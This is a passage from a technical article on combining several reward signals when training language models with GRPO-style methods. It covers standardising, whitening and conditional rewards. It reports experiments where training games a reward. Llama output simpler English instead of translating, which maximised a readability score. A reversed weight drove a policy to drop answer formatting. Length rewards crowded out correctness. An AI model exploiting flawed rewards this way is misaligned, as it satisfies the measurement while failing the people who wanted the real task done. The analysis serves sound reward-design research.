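| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| | School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| | GDP per head | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| | Opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| | Staff–student ratio | 0.20 | 0.21 |
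| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.06 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. The university ranking gave employers' opinions half the weight of the staff–student ratio, but they had more than twice the influence. Only the 2010 Human Development Index came close to its stated priorities, with ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 for its three equally weighted components.

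Changing the weights can't always make the measured influence match the intended one unless some weights are negative. Assuming linear relationships, Paruolo and colleagues derived the weights that would make the two match and showed that there is only one solution. For four of the five indices built as weighted sums, that solution included negative weights. A negative weight could mean subtracting points for school enrolment, which would make no sense, so in practice the developers of those indices couldn't reach their stated priorities by re-weighting.

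For example, suppose two standardised indicators have a correlation of 0.8 and the second has a weight of zero. The total then equals the first indicator, but its squared correlation with the second is still 0.64. Only a negative weight on the second indicator can bring its measured influence below 0.64.

The correlation ratio has no sign, which is a drawback for training. In the running example, the squared correlations with the sum are 0.996 for helpfulness and 0.85 for harmlessness. Harmlessness appears very influential only because the total reliably rises as harmlessness falls. The covariance share is more useful here because it has a sign, the property that bothered Paruolo and colleagues.

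### Correlated rewards count more than once

Standardising each reward before adding them together removes the differences in spread but leaves the correlations between rewards. If two rewards rise and fall together, whatever they share is counted twice in the sum.

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured the effect while training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to write function calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.5. Further runs added a length reward with a weight of 0.3, then a structure reward with a weight of 0.2. The model earned the format, length and structure rewards only when its accuracy score was above zero, so the rewards tended to rise and fall together.

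For standardised rewards with correlations ρ_jk, the variance of the weighted sum is

Σ w_k² + Σ w_j w_k ρ_jk, where the second sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k.

With two rewards, the average correlation was 0.645. The rewards' own terms add up to 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and the cross-reward terms add up to 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.645 = 0.645, which is 34% of the total variance. The cross-reward share was 49% with three rewards and 57% with four.

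The covariance shares show which rewards gain from the correlations. In the three-reward setting, accuracy would account for 75% of the variance and length for 7% if the rewards were uncorrelated. With the measured correlations, accuracy accounts for 58% and length for 15%. These figures apply to rewards standardised over the whole batch of prompts. The correlations between rewards across answers to a single prompt may differ, and Olaleye and colleagues did not record them.

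Similar correlations appear in larger systems. Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan report that rewards for mathematics and code can correlate with a length reward, and that scores from a general reward model can correlate with both length and a rubric, a list of written requirements that a grader checks one by one. They measure redundancy between two standardised rewards with 1/(1 + |ρ|), which is 1 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.5 for duplicates. Because the formula ignores the sign of ρ, it gives 0.51 for helpfulness and harmlessness in the running example, almost the same value as for duplicates, even though those two rewards oppose each other. The sign of the correlation should therefore be checked too.

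### Whitening and how it can reverse a reward

Whitening makes the standardised rewards uncorrelated while keeping each one as close as possible to the original. Olaleye and colleagues apply the stated weights after this step.

With two rewards, the method works on their sum and their difference. If the correlation is ρ, the sum has variance proportional to 1 + ρ and the difference has variance proportional to 1 − ρ. Whitening shrinks the sum and stretches the difference until the two are equal. If the stated weights are a and b, with a at least as large as b, the weights that end up on the standardised rewards are

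v₁ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

v₂ = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit, and v₂ becomes negative once

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

Beyond that point, training pushes the policy to lower the reward with the smaller weight. The threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. With equal weights, this reversal does not occur.

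Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on school mathematics problems. Accuracy had a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3. The policy earned the format reward only when the answer was both correct and in the requested form. Early in training most correct answers were also well formatted, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and the applied weights were 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. From the reported averages, a correct but badly formatted answer scored roughly 4.9 before the final rescaling, a correct, well-formatted one 0.6, and a wrong one −1.4. Over 500 steps the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Without whitening, accuracy and format both reached 0.86.

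The reversal also lasted longer than the high correlation that caused it. By step 50, the correlation between the two rewards had fallen to about 0.41, below the threshold of 0.55. But the method used a slow-moving average of past correlations, which could not fall below the threshold before about step 58 unless new batches showed negative correlations.

The covariance share's approximation fails here. At step 10, format still had a correlation of about 0.83 with the combined signal, because correct, formatted answers scored well above wrong ones. That suggests format should rise, but the policy could drop the format far more easily than solve more problems, and the grader still accepted the last number in an unformatted answer. So when a method changes the weights, the team should also check the sign of each weight it applies.

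A nearly perfect correlation does not always cause this much damage. In the function-calling runs, the estimated correlation between format and length sometimes reached 1.000 without a collapse. Among answers that earned the length reward, the reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy had little to gain by lowering it.

The benefits of whitening are less clear. Olaleye and colleagues compared it on function calls with GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, which standardises each reward among the answers to one prompt before adding the rewards together. With whitening, training reward was on average 3.8% higher with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, and it was higher in every random seed (seven seeds with three rewards, three with four). Accuracy on unseen prompts did not improve. With three rewards it was 0.438 for whitening and 0.446 for GDPO, a difference that could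 be chance. With four it was about 0.03 lower for whitening, but only two seeds had scores. With two rewards, even training reward was lower with whitening. It isn't clear that whitening caused the gains, since the method also standardises over the whole batch, and Olaleye and colleagues tested the two changes separately only with two rewards.

Bai and colleagues found somewhat better results on standard benchmarks. In a smaller model from Meituan's LongCat family, adding whitening to GDPO raised an instruction-following score from 78.6 to 81.3 and a competition mathematics score from 58.5 to 60.3. The score on a test of hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.8, and one of three coding scores was unchanged to two decimal places. The tables give single scores without the variation between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Bai and colleagues add the whitened rewards with equal weights,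 which rules out a reversal for any pair trained on its own.

Hu and colleagues respond to correlation more cautiously. CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum and changes only its divisor, replacing GRPO's standard deviation with one based on correlations. In their example with three rewards, the reward with the largest scale supplies 91.1% of the total's variance, so it largely determines the size of GRPO's update. CorrGRPO changes the size of each prompt's update but keeps the ranking of the answers, so it can't reverse a reward.

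### What the weights are for

Whether correlation needs correcting at all depends on what the developers want their weights to express. Olaleye and colleagues set out three possibilities.

If the weights are exchange rates between raw rewards, the target is the weighted sum of the average raw rewards, and correlation needs no correction. Adding the raw rewards and then normalising, as GRPO does, follows this target. If the weights apply to the separate information in each reward, so that length should not gain influence just because it correlates with accuracy, whitening applies them as intended. Olaleye and colleagues adopt this reading. If the developers want each standardised reward's covariance with the total to equal its stated weight, they need the weights Σ⁻¹w, where Σ is the correlation matrix and w the list of stated weights. For two rewards with stated weights a > b and correlation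 ρ, these are proportional to a − ρb and b − ρa, so the lighter reward's weight turns negative once ρ exceeds b/a. With stated weights of 1 and 0.5, that happens above a correlation of 0.5, which is much lower than under whitening. Paruolo and colleagues' re-weighting produced negative weights for essentially the same reason.

Developers who set weights by comparing swings or trade-offs have chosen exchange rates between the rewards. A gap between stated and effective weights shows them what training will change first, and correcting it automatically would undo their decision. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats a wide spread as a sign of a stronger learning signal, so it multiplies each standardised reward's weight by the raw reward's spread, which restores the proportions of the raw sum.

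Exchange rates don't protect against duplicates, though. If two reward models both measure helpfulness and each has a weight of 1, helpfulness gets a total weight of 2, and the developers may not have noticed. The simplest fix is to merge them or split one weight between them. Olaleye and colleagues also recommend merging near-duplicates, and they advise against whitening a safety reward unless something prevents its applied weight from going negative. They ran no experiments with safety rewards or reward models, but the formula applies to any pair of rewards.

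### What to log at each step

The trainer has to receive each reward separately. Developers often wrap all the reward functions in one function that returns the weighted sum. Olaleye and colleagues warn that the trainer then receives a single reward, so methods that treat rewards separately silently become ordinary single-reward training. A quick way to check for this is to see whether the table of scores has one column per reward.

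For each reward, the log should contain:

- its mean
- its standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts
- its standard deviation over the whole batch
- its correlation with every other reward, among answers to the same prompt
- its covariance with the total, and its covariance share.

A reward's standard deviation over the whole batch can differ greatly from its standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so a harmlessness reward that gives every answer to a medical question the same low score and every answer to a cooking question the same high score varies widely over the batch but has no effect on training. For GRPO, the covariance share should therefore be computed within each prompt's group and then averaged, leaving out groups where every answer has the same total reward. If the method standardises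 or whitens the rewards first, the calculation should use the transformed rewards and the weights applied to them.

Measurements from a single step are too noisy to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that every reward fluctuates widely from step to step, and it uses averages over 10 steps. Measuring each reward's separate effect on the network's parameters would be more direct but would take too much computation for large language models, according to the paper. Everything in the list above can be calculated from scores that training already computes.

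| Pattern in the log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| One reward has a much larger share than its squared weight would suggest, and a wide spread within prompts | Its scale dominates the sum |
| A share stays negative | The total is rising at that criterion's expense |
| Two rewards have a correlation near 1 | They are near-duplicates and count twice |
| Two rewards have a correlation near −1 | They conflict, and small changes in weight can decide which one wins |
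| The spread is wide over the batch but near zero within prompts | The reward separates prompts, not answers, so its weight has little effect |
| The mean is near its maximum and the spread is small, but the share is not shrinking | The reward is saturated and mostly adds noise |
| The total rises while one mean keeps falling | Training is trading that criterion away |

Saturation is easy to miss because a saturated reward's high score looks like success. In a constructed example in *SAW*, one reward has settled near 1 and varies randomly by about 0.03, while another has just begun to show progress on one of four answers. The noise cancels that progress in the sum, and a different answer gets the highest advantage. *SAW* tracks saturation with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This works for a reward with a true zero, such as a test pass rate, but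 a reward model's zero is arbitrary, so the standard deviation alone is safer for its scores.

The mathematics run shows why the total can't replace these separate records. Between steps 50 and 500, the weighted reward rose from about 0.78 to 0.85 while the format reward fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

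## Putting rewards on a common scale before adding them

If you find in the log that one reward dominates because its scores vary more than the others', the obvious remedy is to rescale the rewards before adding them. MO-GRPO (September 2025) and GDPO (January 2026) do this automatically at every training step. Both methods help when the spreads differ only because the rewards use different units, but they can also make tiny differences between answers a large part of the training signal.

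### Adding first or standardising first

In the running example, with both weights at 1, ordinary GRPO subtracts the mean of 4.2 from the raw sums and divides by their standard deviation of 1.51. The division can't correct an imbalance between the rewards, because it scales both by the same number. MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward within the group before adding them.

| Answer | GRPO advantage | Helpfulness, standardised | Harmlessness, standardised | MO-GRPO advantage |
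|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.32 | 1.39 | −1.62 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.28 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| D | −1.45 | −1.39 | 0.97 | −0.41 |

GRPO reinforces A, the most harmful answer, more than any other. MO-GRPO reinforces B and C and discourages the two extremes.

GDPO also standardises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its stated weight and adds the results. It then standardises the sum over the whole batch of prompts. The combined scores already average zero on every prompt, so this last step just divides every advantage in the batch by the same number and doesn't change the balance between the rewards. Without it, advantages grow as developers add rewards (their standard deviation is √K for K uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1), and Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge.

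The batch step changes the size of the updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, GDPO's advantages are √(B/M) times GRPO's if answers differ in score on only M of the B prompts in a batch. Once three quarters of the prompts have no variation in score, the remaining prompts get updates twice as large as under GRPO.

Using one divisor for the whole batch also preserves the effect of small weights. Suppose every answer to a coding prompt fails its tests, so that only a style reward with a weight of 0.1 varies. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is 0.1 times that of the style scores, so the 0.1 cancels and style gets a full-sized update, as if its weight were 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an experiment on language-model agents in which changing the weight of an auxiliary reward over a tenfold range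 made no difference, and training collapsed at every setting. Under GDPO, the divisor comes mostly from other prompts, so the weight of 0.1 still reduces the style update.

### How spread determines influence

Ichihara and colleagues prove a formula for how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward. If reward i has standard deviation σ_i and the totals have standard deviation σ, then

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ_i σ),

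where X_i is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. The proof assumes an unlimited number of answers per prompt. For uncorrelated rewards the formula reduces to σ_i/σ, so two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. After standardising, K uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two.

The units and zero point of each reward no longer matter either, which is convenient for reward models.

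Two standardised rewards have equal influence on the advantage even when they are correlated, but that influence can be weak. If their correlation is ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage. In the running example, ρ is −0.94, so each reward's correlation with the advantage is only 0.17. The two rewards nearly cancel, which is why the MO-GRPO advantages in the table are so small. With three rewards, influence can become unequal again. If two are duplicates and the third is independent, the duplicates each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third has 0.45.

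### Tests of MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. Each of the 50 actions had a hidden quality, which three rewards measured with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one to make the two conflict. With eight samples per step and five random seeds, MO-GRPO raised all three rewards, while GRPO raised the two more accurate ones slowly or not at all.

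A short calculation explains the gap. While the policy still picks actions at random, the noise in the raw sum has about three times the standard deviation of the real differences between actions. Standardising reduces that ratio to less than half. But the test's design favours standardising, because the reward with the widest spread is also the least accurate. Among real reward models, the least accurate may have the narrowest spread.

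In the translation runs, three models of about 3 billion parameters learned to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a neural network's score for translation accuracy, and jReadability, which estimates how easy Japanese text is to read. Readability scores varied two to three times as much as BLEURT scores. GPT-4o-mini judged each trained model's translations against those of the same model before training, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

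| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

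GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, and the effect was strongest in Llama. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, Llama wrote a simpler English sentence instead of translating it into Japanese. Because the output contained no difficult Japanese words, it scored 0.99 on readability, but it scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO version was in Japanese and scored 0.40 on readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. Sampling more answers per prompt did not help GRPO. When the number of answers increased from two to six, Sarashina's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

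The win rates are harder to interpret because Qwen's two scores barely changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The judge must have been responding to something that neither score measures, and no people rated the translations.

Repairing the faulty reward mattered more than rescaling it. When Llama was trained to translate into Chinese with a similar pair of rewards, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in another language, the figure dropped to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and their win rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. However, developers can only add such a penalty once they have noticed the problem, whereas standardising gave some protection beforehand.

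Standardising rewards can also leave training with little effect when the rewards conflict. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. For Llama, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting rewards, but a team might disagree because neither reward improved much.

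The problem was milder in larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary GRPO improved readability without lowering BLEURT at all.

### GDPO's argument and its tool-calling results

Liu and colleagues object to the raw sum for a different reason. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt, and each can earn two pass/fail rewards. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer passes both checks in the second case. Before its batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

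GRPO loses information when it gives the same advantage to answers with the same weighted total, but this isn't always a mistake. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish such answers, and treats this as a loss of information too. If the weights are exchange rates between rewards, however, answers with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. GDPO gives them different advantages only by changing the exchange rates.

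Standardising each reward before adding them doesn't always separate answers with the same total. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages are not zero, but the two standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero too.

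The experiments are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Each run lasted 100 steps, with four answers per prompt, and they averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
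| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest, particularly on the larger model. Liu and colleagues attribute the more striking 0% to unstable training, but there may be a more specific reason. GRPO ranks the answers to a given prompt identically with or without the division, so the division changes only how much each prompt counts. When all four answers to a prompt are about equally correct and differ only in format, their totals differ by about 1, whereas correctness can make totals differ by 6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives prompts where only the format differs a full-sized update. Without the division, those prompts may have too little weight for the model to learn the format.

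Olaleye and colleagues later compared GDPO and GRPO on function calls, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but a much smaller batch. GDPO's training reward was 7.5% higher than GRPO's with three rewards and 12.6% higher with four. On unseen prompts, GDPO was more accurate only with three rewards, scoring 0.446 against 0.397, and GRPO's scores with three rewards varied widely between seeds. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474, and with four they were almost level.

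Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) independently arrived at the same calculation as MO-GRPO in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* and used it to train a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with GRPO, though the results don't show how much accuracy would vary between runs.

A common scale doesn't make rewards equally easy to raise. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model maximised an easy length reward first under both methods.

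### When the small differences are noise

Olaleye and colleagues derived what standardising within each prompt optimises. If σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the answers to prompt x, and the standard deviations count as constants during the update, the objective is

average over prompts of Σ (w_k / σ_k(x)) · (average of reward k on prompt x).

The weight on each raw reward is therefore w_k / σ_k(x), which grows as the answers become more alike. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticizes GDPO for still weighting rewards implicitly and letting conflicting rewards work against each other in the same update.

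Suppose four new answers have the same helpfulness scores as before, 6, 4, 3 and 1, but harmlessness scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. All four are harmless, so the first is the best choice. But the standard deviation of harmlessness is now only 0.007, so standardising makes one point of harmlessness count as much as about 255 points of helpfulness. The combined scores are −0.03, 0.28, −0.28 and 0.03. The least helpful answer scores higher than the most helpful one because of a 0.02 difference in harmlessness, which is probably well within the reward model's error.

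Developers usually add a small constant, ε, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This stabilises a reward that is exactly constant within a group, since its standardised scores are then zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes ε as stabilising a nearly constant reward, but Olaleye and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, as do Ichihara and colleagues in their sample code, and that is far too small to make much difference when the standard deviation is 0.007.

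How much this matters depends on the type of reward. With four answers per prompt, a pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it varies, so its weight barely changes between prompts. Scores from reward models are continuous and have no such lower limit. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that GDPO wasted some of its updates in this way on the narrow length reward in their runs, but they did not test this explanation.

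GRPO has a similar weakness even with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the random error in a prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation quadruples this bound. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation also acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where rewards vary less. That analysis uses rewards of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, so even a rare difference between answers is real. The two findings are compatible because the division helps when a small spread reflects a rare success and harms when it reflects measurement error.

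### Verma's failed runs

Verma (2026) gives the clearest report of failure, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on a small budget. Verma trained an agent that answers questions over several rounds of searching. Its five rewards covered the accuracy of the answer, whether the sources supported it, cost, redundant searches and unwanted actions. Verma's method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO), shares its abbreviation with Liu and colleagues' method, but the book distinguishes the two. Both standardise each reward within the group before combining them.

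None of the four versions beat the earlier approach, a single combined reward in which the secondary rewards depended on a correct answer.

| Version | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | five rewards, standardised separately | failed |
| G2 | rewards for search strategy | unstable, crashed |
| G3 | strategy rewards that depend on correctness | ran out of memory around step 213, no learning |
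| G4 | rewards based on the marginal benefit of each search | no learning by about step 250 |

Verma blames correlated rewards and a diluted accuracy signal. Dilution is plausible, because when five uncorrelated, standardised rewards are added with equal weights, accuracy contributes only a fifth of the sum's variance. Correlation is a less complete explanation, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other. Only conflicting rewards would cancel, as accuracy and cost might if better answers need more searches.

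This evidence is weak because it comes from one task, the book gives no scores for the four versions, one of them stopped for lack of memory, and Verma changed other things between versions. The successful baseline also used a separate technique to keep the model's outputs varied. The runs don't show that standardising caused the failures, and they are even weaker evidence about Liu and colleagues' version, which has a batch step. They are still a reason to be careful about giving four minor rewards the same scale as the main one. Verma advises first making the minor rewards depend on correctness, then standardising one of them only if its variance still overwhelms the main reward.

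### Where the scale should come from

Developers can take the standard deviation from a fixed reference set, from the current batch or from the answers to each prompt.

| Source | Exchange rate between raw rewards | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | constant | reward models, and weights that express exchange rates | goes out of date, or doesn't fit new kinds of prompts |
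| Batch | drifts as the policy and prompts change | large, mixed batches with unknown or shifting scales | differences between prompts distort it |
| Group | different on every prompt | pass/fail checks, and rewards whose units vary by prompt | amplifies noise when answers score alike |

Fixed calibration seems the best default for reward models. Ichihara and colleagues tried it on translation, using means and standard deviations from an older dataset, and it prevented the one-sided optimisation almost as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group. They also warn that the statistics differ between types of text, which could make training unstable. In Llama's Japanese translations, average readability ranged from 0.43 for news to 0.74 for social media, but the standard deviation ranged only from 0.161 to 0.225. Fixing only the standard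 deviation and still subtracting each group's mean may therefore be safer.

A team samples several answers per prompt from the starting model and computes each reward's variance within each prompt. The square root of the average variance over the prompts is s_k, the scale for reward k. Dividing each reward by its s_k is the same as running ordinary GRPO with weights of w_k / s_k, so it needs no new training code. Because s_k stays fixed, a reward's influence fades as the reward saturates and its spread shrinks. Normalizing with group statistics instead would keep restoring that influence. The team needs to measure s_k again if the policy's answers change a lot.

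A team that has set exchange rates by comparing swings should keep the raw sum. If the trainer standardises the rewards anyway, the team has to rescale the weights to compensate. In the running example, the standard deviations are 0.308 for harmlessness and 1.803 for helpfulness, so a weight of 4.4 on raw harmlessness becomes 4.4 × 0.308 / 1.803 = 0.75 on standardised harmlessness, with helpfulness at 1. If the trainer uses group statistics, this conversion is right for only one prompt, because the standard deviations change from prompt to prompt.

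Batch statistics need no reference set and are less noisy than statistics from four or eight answers. But a standard deviation over the whole batch includes differences between prompts, so dividing by it shrinks a reward that varies mainly from prompt to prompt. Averaging the variances within prompts avoids this. Some batch methods also subtract the batch mean instead of the group mean, which tends to favour any answer to an easy prompt. In a small control experiment by Olaleye and colleagues with two rewards and three seeds, standardising this way gave a training reward of 0.965, against 0.986 for GDPO. In another setting the gap was 0.004.

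Group statistics make most sense when the same difference in score matters more on some prompts than on others. Saving a second matters a great deal for a program that runs in two seconds and hardly at all for one that takes an hour. For continuous scores, one safeguard is to set a minimum divisor near the size of the reward model's typical error. With a minimum of 0.1 for harmlessness, the four nearly identical harmlessness scores add between −0.1 and 0.1 to the totals, and the most helpful answer has the highest total, 1.29.

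## Preventing an easy reward from crowding out a hard one

Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how hard they are to earn. A model can learn to shorten its answers within a few dozen training steps, but getting better at competition mathematics takes hundreds. Training raises the easier reward first, and if the two conflict, the harder one falls in the meantime.

Reducing the easy reward's weight often has little effect. Developers have had more success with granting the easy reward only when the model has earned the hard one, and with changing the weights during training.

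### Why a smaller weight can change little

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem. The correctness reward was 1 for a right final answer, and the length reward was 1 for any answer of up to 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Under GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept rising. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch got much longer even though the average length reward stayed near its maximum.

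Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME, a difficult school competition, and 85.6% of its answers there were over the length limit.

| Weight on length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
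| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long answers. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, and even at that weight accuracy was lower than before training.

Lowering the weight on a reward for staying under a length limit may have little effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the length reward has weight w. If a short answer is right with probability p and a long one with probability q, the short answer earns p + w on average and the long one earns q, so the long answer earns more only when q − p is greater than w. At a weight of 0.5, the extra length has to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to benefit that much from a longer answer, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all push nearly every answer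 under the limit. Standardising the rewards moves the threshold, but there is still a range of weights over which little changes.

### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

A conditional reward replaces the easy reward r_k with

r̃_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where r_l is the harder reward and t is a threshold. Liu and colleagues applied this to length, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

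In the calculation above, a short answer now earns p(1 + w) on average, and a long one still earns q. The long answer earns more when q/p is greater than 1 + w. With a weight of 1, the extra length must more than double the chance of success. On a hard problem with p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the ordinary length reward favours the short answer by 1.1 to 0.3, but the conditional one favours the long answer by 0.3 to 0.2. On an easy problem with p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, both rewards favour the short answer. The condition therefore permits long answers mainly where they help most. It also stops the length reward from driving updates on problems where every sampled answer is wrong.

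The results fit this account. Under GDPO with a length weight of 1, the condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier set of problems, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and the share of over-long answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

The AIME gain is less certain than its size suggests. The 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so 4.6 percentage points is fewer than two problems, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between training runs. Average accuracy over all five test sets rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. Under GRPO, the condition left the five-set average at 68.3%, although it allowed many more over-long answers.

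Liu and colleagues add that weights reflect priorities more accurately once the condition is in place. This is clearest under GRPO, where lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25 raised the average share of over-long responses from 10.7% to 14.6%, 17.1% and 20.2%. Under GDPO, the shares were 4.9%, 12.1%, 12.3% and 13.8%, so most of the change came with the first reduction.

The coding runs included an easy, unconditional reward, given to any program that ran without errors, even if its output was wrong. Adding this reward under GDPO cut the share of faulty programs on all four test sets, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed fell slightly on all four, by at most 3.3 percentage points. Under GRPO, that share rose on three of the four, so the extra reward may not have caused the drop under GDPO.

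### Where conditional rewards go wrong

In the running example, suppose an answer's helpfulness score counts only if its harmlessness score is at least 0.5. A's total drops from 6.2 to 0.2, and B wins with 4.7. If the threshold were 0.7, B would only just pass, and underestimating its harmlessness by 0.01 would cut its total from 4.7 to 0.69. Because small errors near a hard threshold can change the total this much, hard thresholds suit exact checks better than reward models.

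The zero in the formula can also cause trouble because reward models often give negative scores. An answer that meets the condition but scores −2 on helpfulness would get a lower reward than one that fails the condition and receives 0. Developers can prevent this by shifting the scores so that the lowest is above zero, or by adding a fixed bonus for meeting the condition.

Conditional rewards are also a poor match for whitening, which can end up penalising them, as in Olaleye and colleagues' mathematics runs.

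Finally, the condition has to make sense for the criterion. The reward for brevity can depend on correctness, since brevity is worth little in a wrong answer, but the reward for harmlessness shouldn't, because a wrong answer can still do harm.

### Switching between safety and helpfulness

An early case of conditional scoring comes from Meta's chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each giving scores between 0 and 1. The developers tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The combined score was

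- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

They converted this number R to log(R / (1 − R)), standardised it, and subtracted a KL penalty.

Because the rule never adds the two scores, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged by this threshold were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. On prompts without a tag, the other 45% of unsafe responses would be scored on helpfulness alone.

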